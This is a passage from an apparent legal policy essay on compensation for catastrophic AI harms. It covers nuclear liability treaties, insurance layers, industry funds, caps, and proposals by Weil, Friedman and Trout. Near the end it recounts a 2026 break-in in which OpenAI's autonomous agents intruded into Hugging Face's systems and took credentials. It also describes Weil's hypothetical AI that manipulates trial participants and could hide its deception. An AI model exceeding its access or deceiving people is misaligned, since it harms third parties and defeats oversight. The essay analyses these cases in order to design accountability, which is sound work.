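The factory owner would benefit because she could claim full compensation from the cloud company in B even if the deployer had no money. Porcaro's list oddly omits the developer in A, which would be strictly liable only if it also hosted or used the model, as OpenAI did when it tested its agents. In the hypothetical case it did neither, so she would have to sue it on another basis, such as negligence. Adding developers to the list would easily fix this.

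The cloud company would object that it rents out computers and can't judge every customer's agent. It might watch its customers more closely, raise its prices or turn small firms away. The rule could also be harsh on users, since a customer who gave a harmless-looking instruction could, in theory, owe the whole $50 billion.

Porcaro acknowledges that courts have traditionally applied the ultrahazardous label to activities that threaten injury or property damage, rather than financial loss or data theft. The factory owner's ruined machinery might qualify, but the shopkeeper's lost sales probably would not. Another difficulty, which he does not discuss, is that the American test set out in *Standards of Liability* depends partly on whether the activity is in common use. Using a chatbot clearly is, but testing autonomous agents that can hack other companies is much less common, so his proposal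 looks strongest for the kind of accident that prompted it.

### The company first, then the state

Combining company and state liability makes sense if liability should depend on who had control and who profited, as well as on who can pay. The developer made the detailed decisions and earned the revenue, so it should pay first. The state could have stopped the developer and benefits from having the industry, so it has some reason to cover part of the remaining loss. Making the developer pay first also gives it more reason to be careful than if the state covered the full loss.

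The objection to using public money remains, although A could charge developers for the guarantee. A would also have to accept some liability without fault, which states have long resisted. But a limited contribution is easier to accept than an open-ended bill, and members of the nuclear treaties already make such commitments. The Paris Convention does not change states' general duties to one another. Under a similar AI treaty, D could still claim separately against A if A had failed to supervise the developer properly.

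In the invented case, the most workable order is probably for the developer to pay first, then the cloud company and the deployer if they are liable under ordinary law, and then A for an agreed part of what remains. This gives claimants a single defendant to start with and still lets them recover money from the other companies.

### Open-weight models and state-directed developers

When a developer publishes an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters and run them on their own machines. The developer can't recall or repair those copies, and there may be no outside host to shut them down.

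Two rules in nuclear law might apply, with opposite results. Liability passes to another operator once it takes charge of nuclear material, but if the material is stolen, lost or abandoned, liability generally stays with the operator whose installation it came from. Downloading a model looks more like a willing handover. However, the recipient of nuclear material is another designated operator with insurance, whereas the recipient of a model may be a student renting a server.

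A convention could let liability pass from the developer to people who download a model only if they register and show that they have insurance. Developers would fairly object that they would otherwise be liable indefinitely for what strangers do with a model they had given away. Many might stop publishing frontier models, which people would welcome or regret depending on how dangerous they think the models are. Putting all the liability on whoever downloads the model would let developers keep releasing models openly, but victims would often have no one to sue who could pay compensation.

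The main objections to state liability are much weaker when the developer takes orders from its government. If a state's defence ministry commissioned the model and decided when to release it, the state controlled the risk and expected the benefit. The Paris Convention on nuclear liability already provides for claims against member states and does not let them plead immunity from the competent court's jurisdiction.

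Government direction is often less obvious, however. A might own a fifth of the developer, be its largest customer, or informally tell its managers what it expects. D would have trouble proving any of this from outside. A could also designate a company with little money as the operator and hide its own role.

Austria's 1998 law deals with private companies that try something similar. It treats the licence holder as an operator, along with anyone else who is entitled to control the plant and can take its profits. Similar wording might cover a ministry that ran an AI developer, although a ministry that wanted military advantage could argue that there were no profits to take.

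## How much would be paid, and from what money?

Even if a convention names the right company, the developer in the invented case can pay only $10 billion of the $50 billion. Liability treaties cover large losses in layers. The liable company's insurance pays first, then the company itself up to its cap, then sometimes a fund that the rest of the industry pays into, and finally governments. Each layer pays only when the losses have used up the one before it.

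An insurer in the bottom layer pays something in almost every accident, but a government in the top layer may pay nothing for decades. The government can therefore easily promise the money without thinking hard about how much it might have to pay.

### The nuclear layers

The revised Paris and Brussels conventions on nuclear accidents took effect in January 2022. NEA's *New treaties to strengthen rights of people affected by nuclear accidents* (2021), an announcement by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, gives their layers:

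1. The operator is liable for at least €700 million and must hold insurance or another financial guarantee for the amount its national law requires.
2. The state where the reactor stands adds up to €500 million of public money.
3. The members of the Brussels convention together add up to €300 million.

Only the first of the three amounts is a minimum, although Tran describes all three that way. If a state makes its operators liable for more, the state itself has to add less, and nothing once the operator's share reaches €1.2 billion. Together, the layers would pay about 3% of the losses in the invented case.

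The state also guarantees the first layer. It must ensure that victims receive the required amount even if the operator's insurance is missing or insufficient, for example because the insurer went bankrupt or the policy contains an exclusion.

Fixed amounts can become out of date. Before the revision, the Paris convention's minimum was 5 million special drawing rights (SDRs), the IMF's unit of account, or about €6 million in 2021. Governments agreed on the new amounts in 2004 and took almost 18 years to bring them into force, although some raised their national limits in the meantime. EU members had to ratify together, and insurers worried about covering environmental restoration and injuries that victims report up to 30 years later. In most member states, insurers still don't cover these late injury claims, which need another guarantee. An AI treaty would do better to let its members raise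 the amounts without ratifying a new agreement each time.

The Vienna Convention is looser and lets each state set its own liability limit. The original version sets a minimum of $5 million for operators, according to the World Nuclear Association's industry guide, *Liability for Nuclear Damage*. A 1997 revision raised the minimum to 300 million SDRs, about $420 million, but only 17 states had joined it by April 2026. Low minimums avoid shutting out poorer countries, but they make victims' compensation depend heavily on where the accident originated.

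A separate treaty, the *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage*, requires the state where the reactor stands to ensure that at least 300 million SDRs are available. Its members then contribute more after an accident, largely in proportion to their nuclear capacity. The United States, Japan and India belong to it.

American law requires the nuclear industry to cover much more. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) describes three layers under the Price-Anderson Act: about $500 million from ordinary insurers, about $13 billion from nuclear operators collectively, and the government above that. The operators' layer alone is several times larger than all the European layers combined. This shared layer is probably the best model for frontier AI, where a few large companies could each pay part of a rival's loss.

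### Trout's proposal for AI developers

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) is the fullest proposal for applying the nuclear model to AI. It recommends special rules for "critical AI occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Cristian Trout, who was also lead author on the 2026 work, wrote it as an independent researcher. He now works for a start-up that insures AI risks, which gives him a commercial interest in the subject.

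A law might define these events by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the thing the AI damaged. The blackout would qualify because of its size and because it hit the power grid. A clear list would settle some of the arguments Tran expects over what counts as an "AI incident". But if the definition depends on the size of the loss, nobody will know which rules apply until someone has added up the losses.

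For these events, a frontier developer's liability would be:

- **Strict.** The developer can still argue that a claimant wrongfully caused the accident or failed to limit her own losses.
- **Exclusive.** This is full channelling, as in the nuclear treaties. Trout thinks developers can usually prevent such accidents most cheaply, especially as models act more independently, and that a single liable company makes better use of scarce insurance.
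- **Limited.** The developer has a cap, but one well above what it could pay from its own assets.

Bankruptcy already limits what victims can collect from a company, so a liability cap above that limit would not reduce what they receive, and compulsory insurance would add money they could not otherwise have collected. He also argues that raising the cap far beyond a very high amount, such as $200 billion, would lead developers to do less AI work without making them more careful. He gives no evidence for that figure.

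Insurance would be compulsory partly because the most successful developers may be those that most underestimate the danger. Premiums would make them pay now for an uncertain future loss. Requiring all developers to insure would also stop the safer ones from opting out and leaving insurers with the most dangerous. In the Financial Times in November 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also called for nuclear-style insurance for AI.

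The proposal does not specify how much insurance developers should carry, and no insurer would cover a liability of $200 billion. Trout would have the state cover uninsurable losses. In a companion paper, Trout (2024) cites the American government's support for terrorism insurance and nuclear operators as precedents. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* also proposes a scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act.

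### What insurers cover now

AI companies already buy insurance that covers mistakes in technology products, such as wrong information or faulty code, and insurance that covers injuries and property damage. A few cyber policies might also pay if a carelessly built agent made a data breach worse. Most of these policies don't mention AI. Insurers call this "silent coverage", and Trout and colleagues report that it made up over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026. The researchers also find that insurers are increasingly adding exclusions for AI.

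Insurance brokers expect existing policies to pay for most of the small AI accidents seen so far, but those policies are less likely to cover catastrophes. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considers it "all but guaranteed" that they exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. The blackout is a failure of critical infrastructure, so the developer's ordinary insurance would probably pay the factory owner nothing.

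The firm in C that deployed the agent might have no cover either. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, so a defect in one model could lead thousands of policyholders to claim at once. Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude losses from the failure of an underlying model until they can manage the risk. The exclusion protects insurers, but it removes cover for losses that a convention would need them to pay.

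From conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover if a law required developers to insure against catastrophes. The premium would be 6–10% of the amount insured, so a $500 million policy would cost $30–50 million. He expects supply to fail "much past $500 million". If this rough estimate is right, ordinary insurance would pay about one cent per dollar of losses in the invented case.

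Companies in established industries can get far more cover. By his estimate, the best-insured ones combine several policies to reach totals in the low tens of billions of dollars, but certainly no more than $20 billion. Frontier developers can't get nearly that much. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already can't buy enough cover for the lawsuits they face, which concern much smaller harms than a national blackout. The largest technology companies often insure themselves through a subsidiary called a captive, which brings in little outside money because the parent company owns the insurer.

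*Underwriting the Agent Economy* is more hopeful. It argues that AI insurance policies worth billions of dollars are achievable by 2030 if insurers share data on incidents, agree on what their policies mean and test AI systems directly. Underwriters now rely heavily on annual questionnaires, which are a poor guide to a technology that changes every few months. The paper's contributors include people from insurers, brokers, universities, OpenAI and Anthropic, though not all endorse every claim.

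Some money could also come from catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn high interest but lose their capital if a specified disaster happens. These bonds are expensive and provide only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover. Trout and colleagues expect private markets to struggle with losses in the low tens of billions and to need government help with larger ones. Even on their optimistic view, the losses from the blackout are too large for private insurance.

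### When insurance makes companies safer

Insurance can make a company less careful because the insurer pays for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. The 2025 study examines when insurers reduce harm despite this. Insurers can inspect their customers, charge risky ones more and refuse to cover the riskiest. Whether this helps depends on how careless the companies would otherwise be and how hard the insurer tries to change them.

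Trout finds that frontier AI developers are often careless. They are racing for customers, and each gains from safety research that its rivals pay for. A disaster at one company could ruin the reputation of them all, but each would prefer that the others pay to prevent it. Trout had expected the main problem to be that developers could not pay for a catastrophe. Instead, figures for 2025 suggested that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could each survive a $20 billion liability, while many start-ups could not. The developer in the invented case is closer to the start-ups.

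Insurers tend to work hardest at assessing risk when they have a few customers who could each cause an enormous loss. They can't wait to learn the risks from accidents, as they might with cars. American nuclear insurers employ engineers who inspect the plants. In the 1970s, the insurers estimated one serious incident for every 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right, while a government report had estimated one every 20,000 years. But insurers did not foresee the September 11 attacks, and frontier AI could easily cause an accident that nobody had imagined.

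Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose argument Trout answers, doubt that insurers will price AI cover in ways that make companies safer. Their view has some support from cyber insurance, where insurers have sometimes supplied lawyers who stop investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, because the findings might prove negligence. Strict liability would remove much of the reason for withholding them.

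The study recommends that a few frontier developers each carry at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, with no exclusion for infrastructure failures and no use of captives. Commercial insurers would probably supply only about a quarter of that, so Trout wants the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each member would pay according to its risk and the scale of its work, and the members would have good reason to monitor one another. If the developers refused to form a mutual, the government could force insurers to cover them through a joint pool, probably at a higher price. American nuclear operators use a mutual for some risks and a joint pool for others.

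A mutual would still need a lot of capital, and a flaw shared by several members' models could produce several huge claims at once. Competing developers would also have to trust the mutual with details of their unreleased models. Trout is writing about American policy, so a convention would have to settle whether a developer in A could join a mutual based elsewhere, and which country's regulators would check that the mutual could pay claims.

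### Who would pay into a fund?

A fund spreads part of the loss across the industry, and the way it raises money determines who bears the cost.

| Source of money | Who bears the cost | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Levy on revenue | Developers and their customers | Misses models that a company gives away or uses only internally |
| Levy on computing power | Companies that train or run large models | Charges too little for dangerous models that need little computing power |
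| Levy on usage | Deployers and users | Misses copies of open-weight models on private machines |
| Calls after an incident | The developers still in business | The money may arrive late or not at all |
| State contributions | Taxpayers | The public pays for a private company's accident |

A revenue levy would be the easiest to start with, because companies already keep accounts. If frontier developers together earned $200 billion a year, a 1% levy would raise $10 billion in five years. If an accident happened in the second year, the fund would still be mostly empty, so it would need permission to borrow. A levy on computing power could use figures that some proposed safety treaties would already require companies to report.

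A flat levy charges a careful developer as much as a careless one of the same size. The American Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel, has this weakness. Trout thinks such funds give companies the least reason to be careful and make sense only alongside strict regulation. An AI fund could charge more to developers with poor safety records, but someone would have to judge those records.

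Collecting money from developers only after an incident avoids charging them for a disaster that may never happen. American nuclear operators have shared losses this way since 1975. But the prospect of having to pay did not lead them to police one another effectively, which they began to do only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. A large AI accident might also frighten investors away from the whole industry, leaving the surviving developers short of money when they had to pay.

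States could divide their contributions as the nuclear supplementary convention does, partly by capacity and partly by the scale the United Nations uses to share its costs. For AI, capacity might mean the computing power in a country's data centres. B, which only hosts the model, would then pay a good deal for a developer it doesn't supervise. Counting the revenue of developers based in each country would put more of the cost on A.

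The most practical arrangement is probably a small levy from the start, higher for developers with worse records, with further payments collected from the industry if the reserve runs out. The levy would pay the first claims, and collecting more only when needed would avoid making the industry set aside $10 billion in advance.

### The layers in the invented case

Suppose A, D and E belong to a convention that caps the developer's liability at an illustrative $5 billion, including its insurance. The fund and the member states then add fixed amounts.

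| Layer | Pays | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Developer, up to its cap | $4.5 billion | $5 billion |
| Industry fund | $10 billion | $15 billion |
| States | $5 billion | $20 billion |
| Nobody | $30 billion | $50 billion |

Victims receive $20 billion, or 40 cents per dollar of loss. If the factory owner's ruined machinery was worth $2 million, she gets $800,000. The shopkeeper who lost $5,000 in sales gets $2,000 if the treaty covers purely economic losses. If it doesn't, and such losses make up half of the $50 billion, the shopkeeper gets nothing and the factory owner gets 80 cents per dollar. The treaty's definition of damage could therefore matter as much to her as the size of the fund.

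The states would also have to divide their $5 billion. If they used the same proportions as the Brussels convention's two public layers, A would pay about $3.1 billion and all the members together would pay the other $1.9 billion.

The cap lets the developer keep $5 billion of the $10 billion it could have paid, while taxpayers contribute $5 billion. Without the cap, and with the same contributions from the fund and the states, the total would be $25 billion, or 50 cents per dollar. This is why Trout wants the cap to be higher than the developer's assets.

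### Should there be a cap?

Supporters of caps argue that insurers need a limit, that companies need to know the most they could owe, and that governments may reject a treaty without a cap. The World Nuclear Association adds that countries wanted the benefits of nuclear power, so it was reasonable for them to limit what each operator owed and take on the remaining risk.

An insurer needs a limit on its own policy, not on what the developer owes, which weakens the argument about insurers. The revised Paris convention lets a state make an operator's liability unlimited while requiring insurance only up to a fixed amount. An AI treaty could do the same, and the insurer in the hypothetical case would still pay $0.5 billion.

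Predictability is a stronger argument for a cap, since lenders and investors may avoid a company that one accident could destroy. But shareholders already know that the most they can lose is what they invested. A cap below that amount protects them at the victims' expense.

Critics call the cap a subsidy because a company that had to cover the whole risk would pay more for insurance or hold more money in reserve, and some of that cost now falls on the public or on uncompensated victims. By late 2025, people evacuated after the Fukushima nuclear accident had received over ¥11 trillion, roughly $70 billion. The World Nuclear Association denies that the cap is a special subsidy for nuclear power, arguing that the state is the insurer of last resort for everything. But it also reports that insurers have suggested another $10–15 billion of compulsory cover would cost only 0.1–0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour,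 if the policies defined damage narrowly and excluded very late injury claims. If the cover is that cheap, the industry could reasonably pay for it.

A low cap also weakens deterrence. The developer can lose at most $10 billion before it runs out of money, and the illustrative cap lowers that limit to $5 billion. A treaty might need other ways to discourage the worst accidents, such as withdrawing the cap from developers that ignored safety rules.

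On these arguments, unlimited liability with a fixed insurance requirement looks better than a $5 billion cap. But A has a developer to protect and may accept strict liability only in exchange for a cap. D and E would then have to choose between 40 cents per dollar with the cap and at most 20 cents if A stayed out and the fund was never created.

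## What if the loss is too large for any scheme?

A liability scheme can pay out only the money it can collect, and the worst AI disasters might cost more than any developer, fund or government has. A convention would then be less useful for the disasters people fear most than for smaller ones.

How serious this objection is depends on the size of the loss. A loss might bankrupt the developer, as in the invented case. It might exhaust every fund and strain governments. Or it might leave no working court and nobody to make a claim. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), Weil calls all such harms "practically non-compensable" because victims either can't sue or can't collect.

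Liability is supposed to compensate victims, deter carelessness and publicly establish who did wrong. These functions fail at different points.

### What survives as the loss grows

When a loss bankrupts the developer, liability still partly serves all three functions. The factory owner in state D gets some of her money from insurance, the developer's assets and any funds that cover losses above those. The developer still has $10 billion to lose. A court can still hear the evidence and publicly hold the developer responsible, although under strict liability it makes no finding of wrongdoing. Victims who want to know whether the engineers ignored a warning would need a public inquiry, which a treaty could require.

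Some losses could be hundreds of times larger. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and warns that an AI system might be used to spread a deadlier virus. The illustrative scheme with $20 billion to pay out would cover about an eighth of a cent per dollar of such a loss. The factory owner would get $2,500 for machinery worth $2 million. Any real help would come from her government, as it would after a war or an earthquake. A treaty could at least settle who gets paid first, so that injured people are paid before shopkeepers who lost a week's sales.

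A disaster of that size adds no deterrence, because the developer still loses only $10 billion. Deterrence weakens if the developer expects a government to rescue it, a problem Trout calls "charity hazard". Courts could still assign responsibility, but *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that judges sometimes limit liability for enormous losses because they consider such liability unfair or bad for society.

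If no court or claimant remains, there can be no compensation and no public finding of wrongdoing. A liability scheme could have helped only through deterrence, by requiring the developer to pay or do something beforehand. After a regional collapse, in which courts stopped working in D and E but not elsewhere, a treaty could still let survivors sue in another member state.

### Why a developer would skip a worthwhile precaution

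Let p be the chance of a disaster in a given year, D the loss it would cause and A the most the developer can pay. A developer that thinks only about money expects to lose p × min(D, A) a year, where min(D, A) is the smaller of the two amounts.

Suppose the chance of the blackout is 0.1% a year. Society expects to lose 0.1% of $50 billion, or $50 million a year, while the developer expects to lose 0.1% of $10 billion, or $10 million. A precaution that costs $20 million a year and removes the risk would leave society $30 million better off, but the developer will skip it because it would leave the developer $10 million worse off.

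The developer also has no financial reason to make the disaster smaller. If better safeguards would limit the loss to $20 billion, society would save $30 million a year and the developer would save nothing, since it would go bankrupt either way. Weil makes the same point about an AI that kills a million people.

The formula is a simplification. Managers may also care about their reputations or about not hurting people, and a company that could pay the full $50 billion would buy the precaution. But the formula also makes liability look more effective than it is, because it assumes that victims always win. If they could prove their case only half the time, the developer would expect to lose $5 million a year.

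Most replies to the objection try to close the $40 million gap between what society and the developer expect to lose.

### Weil's damages for near misses

Weil would make developers pay for catastrophes they nearly caused. If an AI system caused a smaller harm that a court could deal with, and the facts showed that the harm could easily have been much worse, the developer would pay ordinary compensation plus punitive damages, an extra sum reflecting the uninsurable risk the developer took.

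He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a dangerous drug. The system struggles to recruit people honestly, so it manipulates them into taking part. Some suffer severe side effects, and compensation would cover their injuries. But the case also shows that the system deceives people to reach its goals, and a more capable system might have hidden this until it could do far more damage. The OpenAI break-ins of July 2026 could be a real example if someone who suffered a loss sued, but a near miss that harms nobody gives no grounds for a claim.

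In the invented case, punitive damages would have to average $40 million a year to close the gap. The required size of each award depends on how many near misses occur for every disaster.

| Near misses per disaster | Expected frequency | Punitive award needed each time | Can the developer pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Once in 500 years | $20 billion | No |
| 10 | Once in 100 years | $4 billion | Yes |
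| 1,000 | Once a year | $40 million | Yes |

Weil's rule of thumb is that punitive damages can address harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, but are unlikely to deter the most extreme risks if there are only ten. If a developer can pay at most $10 billion, ten near misses would cover harms of about $100 billion, which is plenty for the blackout. Even 1,000 would cover only $10 trillion, less than the pandemic cost the United States. The proposal therefore works well for a loss that bankrupts one company, but it may fail for the catastrophes that led Weil to propose it. If near misses turn out to be rare, he would consider requiring official approval for AI systems, as the United States does for drugs.

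A developer could also game the rule. Suppose it spent $20 million a year preventing the small, visible accidents and nothing on the underlying danger. It would save $40 million in expected punitive damages while the risk of a blackout stayed the same. Courts could award punitive damages only when the precaution that would have prevented the small accident would also have reduced the larger risk, but they would need to understand the technology well to apply that test.

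Developers would also have a reason to hide near misses. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that on 9 October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the Trump administration's new AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately. The task force threatened only unspecified consequences, which seem mild compared with a $4 billion award.

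### The changes to the law that Weil wants

American courts could not easily make such awards today. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calls for three changes to make companies answer for the conduct of their systems and for catastrophic risks. Across his earlier work he asks for these reforms:

- Courts should treat the creation of powerful AI systems that nobody fully understands as abnormally dangerous, so that developers are strictly liable.
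- Punitive damages should be available without malice or recklessness. Existing law requires one or the other, according to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*.
- Courts should base those damages on harm that could have happened but didn't, for which there is no precedent.
- Legislatures should require liability insurance for training and deploying advanced AI.
- They should also send part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund, and announce the new rules before the first case arises.

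The last two come from the abstract of Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The advance announcement matters because a developer that learns of the rule from the first judgment has already released the model.

Weil thinks state courts could reform punitive damages on their own authority. But a near miss that caused $10 million in ordinary losses might require a punitive award 400 times as large, and American courts worry that very high multiples deny defendants due process.

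A court would also have to estimate the chance and size of a disaster that never happened. In a commentary published by LawAI, Weil calls this a "formidable epistemic challenge". Expert opinion wouldn't help much. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent put the chance of an AI-caused extinction-level event at 5%, while a tenth put it at 25% or more. Weil argues elsewhere that liability avoids the need to agree on how dangerous AI is. That is true of ordinary damages, since the court can wait and count the losses, but damages for a near miss depend on the estimated risk, so a tenfold disagreement about the risk would mean a tenfold disagreement about the damages.

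### Could a treaty include punitive damages?

Many legal systems reject punitive damages because they leave punishment to the criminal law. A treaty that required their courts to award such damages would lose members, and these courts might also refuse to enforce punitive awards from abroad.

Drafters could avoid some of these problems by making the award a charge that the developer owes to the convention's compensation fund. Victims would still receive their ordinary compensation, and the charge would build up money for later disasters. Weil's plan to send part of the damages to a safety fund partly does this. The charge would have to fall outside any cap on the developer's liability. Weil criticises the capped American nuclear scheme, arguing that it makes sense only if the main aim is to compensate people rather than prevent catastrophes.

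A treaty would also have to stop double counting. If a near miss hurt people in five countries, five courts could each charge the developer for the same worldwide risk. A single expert body could estimate that risk, and the fund could collect the charge once. States would still have to accept that an international body could bill one of their companies $4 billion for harm that didn't happen. They have accepted nothing like this in the nuclear treaties.

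### Friedman's shared liability

Friedman, then a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed that when a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all of it, the other frontier developers must pay the rest. He borrowed the idea from American guaranty associations, through which insurers cover claims against a member that has failed.

Each rival's share would depend on how risky it is. Friedman suggests estimating this from its computing power, the number of parameters in its models and its AI revenue. The American agency that insures bank deposits similarly uses a formula to set what it charges banks. But Friedman's figures mostly measure size. A large developer that spent heavily on safety would pay no less than an equally large one that spent nothing, which weakens the incentive he wants to create. A better formula would include the results of safety audits.

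Suppose the developer in A has five equally risky rivals. After the blackout, it pays $10 billion and they pay $8 billion each, so victims receive the full $50 billion. The developer still expects to lose only $10 million a year, so it would still skip the $20 million precaution. Any improvement has to come from the rivals, who together expect to lose $40 million a year from the developer's carelessness.

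Rivals could offer to share the cost of a precaution. The developer would save $10 million by taking it, so it needs another $10 million to break even. One rival would save only $8 million and wouldn't contribute the full $10 million alone. Two such rivals could split it and come out ahead, though each would prefer that others pay. Friedman expects rivals to agree on safety practices, outside audits and shared safety research, since a tool that makes one company safer would reduce what all of them might have to pay. He thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal under American competition law, and suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt.

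The American nuclear industry is a discouraging precedent. Its operators shared losses for years but began policing one another only after an accident frightened them. Frontier developers might start sooner, because they could owe more under Friedman's rule.

A developer might also take more risks if its rivals will cover the excess. Friedman's simplest answer is to make those rivals pay only after the culprit has run out of money. He worries that this could destroy a company close to an important safety discovery, or let a less scrupulous competitor buy its assets, so he considers making rivals pay earlier in special cases, after which the culprit might have to repay them over time. He also points out that developers can already push the excess onto victims, and that rivals are better placed than the public to object.

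The plan depends on courts finding the first developer liable. If they rarely do, its rivals have little to fear and so little reason to watch it.

Making developers share the loss would also fail in a disaster on the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic. Six developers with $10 billion each could pay $60 billion, which is less than half a cent per dollar of a $16 trillion loss. The careful companies would go bankrupt along with the careless one, and the world might lose the people best able to prevent the next accident. A treaty would probably have to cap each rival's contribution, which would leave victims uncompensated for more of the loss.

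Drafters could write shared liability into a treaty without asking any country to accept punitive damages. The bigger problem is that the plan needs all the major developers, including those in countries that distrust each other. If two of the five rivals were in states that stayed out, the other three would owe about $13.3 billion each instead of $8 billion. The two outsiders would have lower costs, so every developer inside would have a reason to move. An American company is also unlikely to let a Chinese competitor inspect its unreleased models, even if competition law allowed it. Independent auditors could inspect the models instead and report to all the developers, but governments might still object on security grounds.

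### Paying before the disaster

A developer could instead pay for the risk every year, whether or not anything goes wrong. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a mandatory government programme that would cover developers' uninsurable losses and charge each developer a fee based on how risky it is. In the invented case, the fee for the part of the loss the developer can't pay would be $40 million a year. If the $20 million precaution reduced that fee to zero, the developer would take it.

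This is the only financial reply that doesn't need a disaster or even a near miss to take effect, so it could work for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to sue. Officials would set the fees by surveying experts, including the developers. To encourage honest answers, Trout would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards people whose answers prove more common than the group predicted.

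A fee that reflected the risk of extinction would amount to a ban. If officials valued each of eight billion lives at only $1 million and put the chance of extinction at one in 10,000 a year, the annual fee would be $800 billion. A lower fee would let development continue but would no longer reflect the risk, and a government that believed the estimate should probably refuse permission instead.

A treaty could let each state collect its own fees while a common panel estimates the risks. Without the panel, a state that wanted to attract developers would be tempted to choose low estimates.

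Money deposited in advance can also help victims who can't find or reach the defendant. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Alston on Bonded Penalties for AI Agents*, 2026), Eric Alston proposes automatic penalties backed by bonds for some AI agents. A bond makes a payment easier to collect, but no bond that a small deployer could afford would come close to $50 billion.

### Regulation first, with liability behind it

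Van der Merwe and colleagues would rely mainly on regulation, possibly including licences for the most dangerous work, and use liability as a supplement. A regulator can order the $20 million precaution whether or not the developer could pay for the blackout, but it must know about the precaution and check that the developer has taken it.

Weil doubts that regulators know enough, because even developers haven't worked out how to make advanced AI safe. He thinks no rules could ensure safety short of a global ban on models above a certain capability level. Liability gives the people who understand the systems best a reason to look for precautions that no official would think of. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept much of this, and also value lawsuits because courts can adapt case by case and companies may find them harder to influence than a single agency.

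The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Weil would consider an approval system if near misses are rare, and the other side would keep liability even with strong regulation. Weil's case is good for losses that a developer can mostly pay, but the case for regulation is stronger for extinction, because a society can't safely rely on experience to learn how many warnings it will get.

A treaty could require its members both to license frontier developers and to make them liable. Several proposed safety treaties already contain something like licensing, but getting states to agree may be harder. The United States hosts several frontier developers, and the White House currently leans towards lawsuits over new rules, even though lawsuits work less well than licensing for the largest losses.

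Criminal penalties could add some deterrence, since a company's inability to pay doesn't shorten a prison sentence. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several American senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models that harm others. A treaty could require members to criminalize reckless development, as anti-bribery treaties do for bribing foreign officials. D and E would then depend on prosecutors in A to charge executives of one of A's most valuable companies.

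## How could victims prove the cause, and who pays if nobody can?

Even under strict liability, the factory owner in D would have to show that an AI system caused the blackout, and usually whose system it was, before she could receive most of the money described so far.

### Four things to prove

Her case has four steps, and different organisations hold the evidence for each.

| What she must show | Evidence she needs | Who has it | How the border gets in the way |
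|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system was involved | Records of the commands that reached the grid's computers | The grid company in D | Very little, unless the commands passed through machines abroad |
| It was this developer's system | Account records and the model's outputs | The cloud company in B and the deployer in C | A court in D usually can't order either company to release them |
| The system caused the blackout | The agent's actions, matched minute by minute with the grid's own records | The deployer in C and the grid company in D | Companies in two countries must release records that may embarrass them |
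| The blackout would not have happened otherwise | Training and test records, and ideally the model itself | The developer in A | A may treat the records as trade or security secrets |

She can't complete even the first step alone, because the grid company has the records and may not want to release them if they show that it ignored warnings about its defences.

The proof required at the fourth step depends on the liability rule. If the developer must pay for any harm its model causes, the victim only has to show that the grid would have kept running that day without the agent. If she must prove a defect or carelessness, she has to show that a safer model or a more careful developer would have prevented the blackout, which requires arguing about how a model that nobody built would have behaved.

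To get the cloud company's records, a court in D would normally send a formal request to the courts in B. The 1970 Hague Evidence Convention sets out how its members do this, but it also lets them reserve the right to refuse requests for documents before trial, and many have. The cloud company might delete its logs while the request was on its way.

The factory owner may also be likely to fail overall even if she is likely to succeed at each step. If her chance is 80% at each step, and the steps are independent, her chance of completing all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

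### What the Hugging Face break-in showed

The best real test of these steps so far is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The case was easy in some ways because OpenAI had built the models, was running them itself and had kept extensive records.

AI agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system. The company had logged more than 17,000 events but didn't know which model was responsible.

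The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to examine its own agents. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind, and Hugging Face confirmed that they matched credentials it knew the attacker had taken. OpenAI made its involvement public on 21 July (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

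Attribution therefore took nine days from the first command and required both companies to compare their records. Even then, their first public accounts differed materially on how the attackers got in, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If OpenAI had stayed silent, Hugging Face might have spent much longer looking for the culprit.

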